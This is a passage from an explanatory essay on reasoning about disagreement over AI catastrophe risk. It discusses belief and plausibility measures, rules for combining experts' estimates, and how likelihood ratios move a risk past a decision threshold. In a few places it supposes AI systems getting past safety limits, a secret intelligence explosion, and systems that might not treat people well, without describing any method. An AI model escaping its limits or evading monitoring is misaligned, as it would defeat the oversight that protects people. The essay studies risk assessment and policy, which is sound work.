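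A mediator who considered iron, platinum and bismuth all possible couldn't agree with all three people either, so trying would expose the conflict. Biesel and colleagues also note that if there is a possibility that everyone takes seriously, agreement between every pair does guarantee a shared prior.

This can't happen in a dispute between two people such as Hana and Ivo, but each camp contains many people, and the adversarial collaboration found large differences within both camps. A mediator who reconciled people in pairs, on whichever futures each pair had in common, might still be unable to put everyone in one space. A safer approach would be to have the whole group discuss a few futures that everyone considers possible.

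### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much a person knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends two further measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between the two is the person's ignorance about the claim.

In Lohn's example, someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because up to four sides could have one. A natural estimate of the probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen.

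| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Catastrophe, possible sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe, possible concerned expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The probability in the last column is the evidence for the claim divided by the total evidence for and against it. The last two rows use the starting medians from the adversarial collaboration. Lohn shows that the two groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe and differed only in the evidence against it and in how much they thought they didn't know. This is only a mathematical possibility because nobody asked the groups how much evidence they thought they had. The question would be useful for Ivo, because his 2% chance that the limits will fail could rest on a lot of evidence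 that they work or on very little evidence either way.

Combining experts' beliefs is harder. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% belief to catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the remainders instead represent belief that no catastrophe will happen, the result depends on how the conflict between the experts is handled. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives 3%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict, rescales what is left, and gives 4.2%.

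This calculation still depends on a prior. Bayes' rule also gives 4.2% if both experts started at 50% and each then found evidence against catastrophe. If both had started at 1% and reached 15% and 20% through independent evidence, the combined probability would be 81%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. They also don't give a decision-maker a single answer, since a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85% for a catastrophe could be a reason to act or to wait.

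### When the disagreement changes a decision

Suppose a safety measure costs one fiftieth as much as the harm it would prevent if a catastrophe were coming, so it is worth adopting if the risk is above 2%. Someone at 0.12%, the median sceptic's final figure in the adversarial collaboration, would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 17 to reach 2%. If a new report has a ratio of 20, their estimate rises to 2.3% and they should support the measure. If, under their model, the same report has a ratio of only 1.5, their estimate rises to 0.18% and they should oppose it.

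| Risk before the report | Risk after, with a ratio of 1.5 | Risk after, with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.075% | 0.99% |
| 0.12% | 0.18% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 20% | 27% | 83% |

Analysts often test a recommendation by varying the prior. With a ratio of 20, the measure is justified for anyone whose prior is above about 0.10%. With a ratio of 1.5, the prior must be above 1.3%. An analyst who varied only the prior would miss the disagreement about the ratio, which determines what the sceptic should do. The expert whose prior is 20% should support the measure at either ratio.

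For Ivo, what the evidence is about matters as much as how strong it is. Even if he became certain that the research feedback is strong, he would put the risk at 2%, so no discovery about research alone could take him past the threshold. But after learning that AI is speeding up research, he would pass it if he raised his probability that the limits will fail from 2% to just over 4%.

Measures with smaller downsides have lower thresholds. If a measure's downsides are a thousandth as large as the harm it would prevent, it is worth adopting when the probability of that harm is above 0.1%, so Hana and Ivo should both have supported it from the start. This may partly explain why the joint statement could endorse independent audits, whistleblower protections and monitoring for secret intelligence explosions.

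*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a similar agreement between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both thought either figure was high enough to require a workable plan. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people. Hana and Ivo left this question out of their table by assuming that any system that got past the limits would cause a catastrophe. If Hana thought such a system had a 90% chance of treating people well, her estimate of the risk after the news would fall from 45% to 4.5%, still above the 2% threshold.
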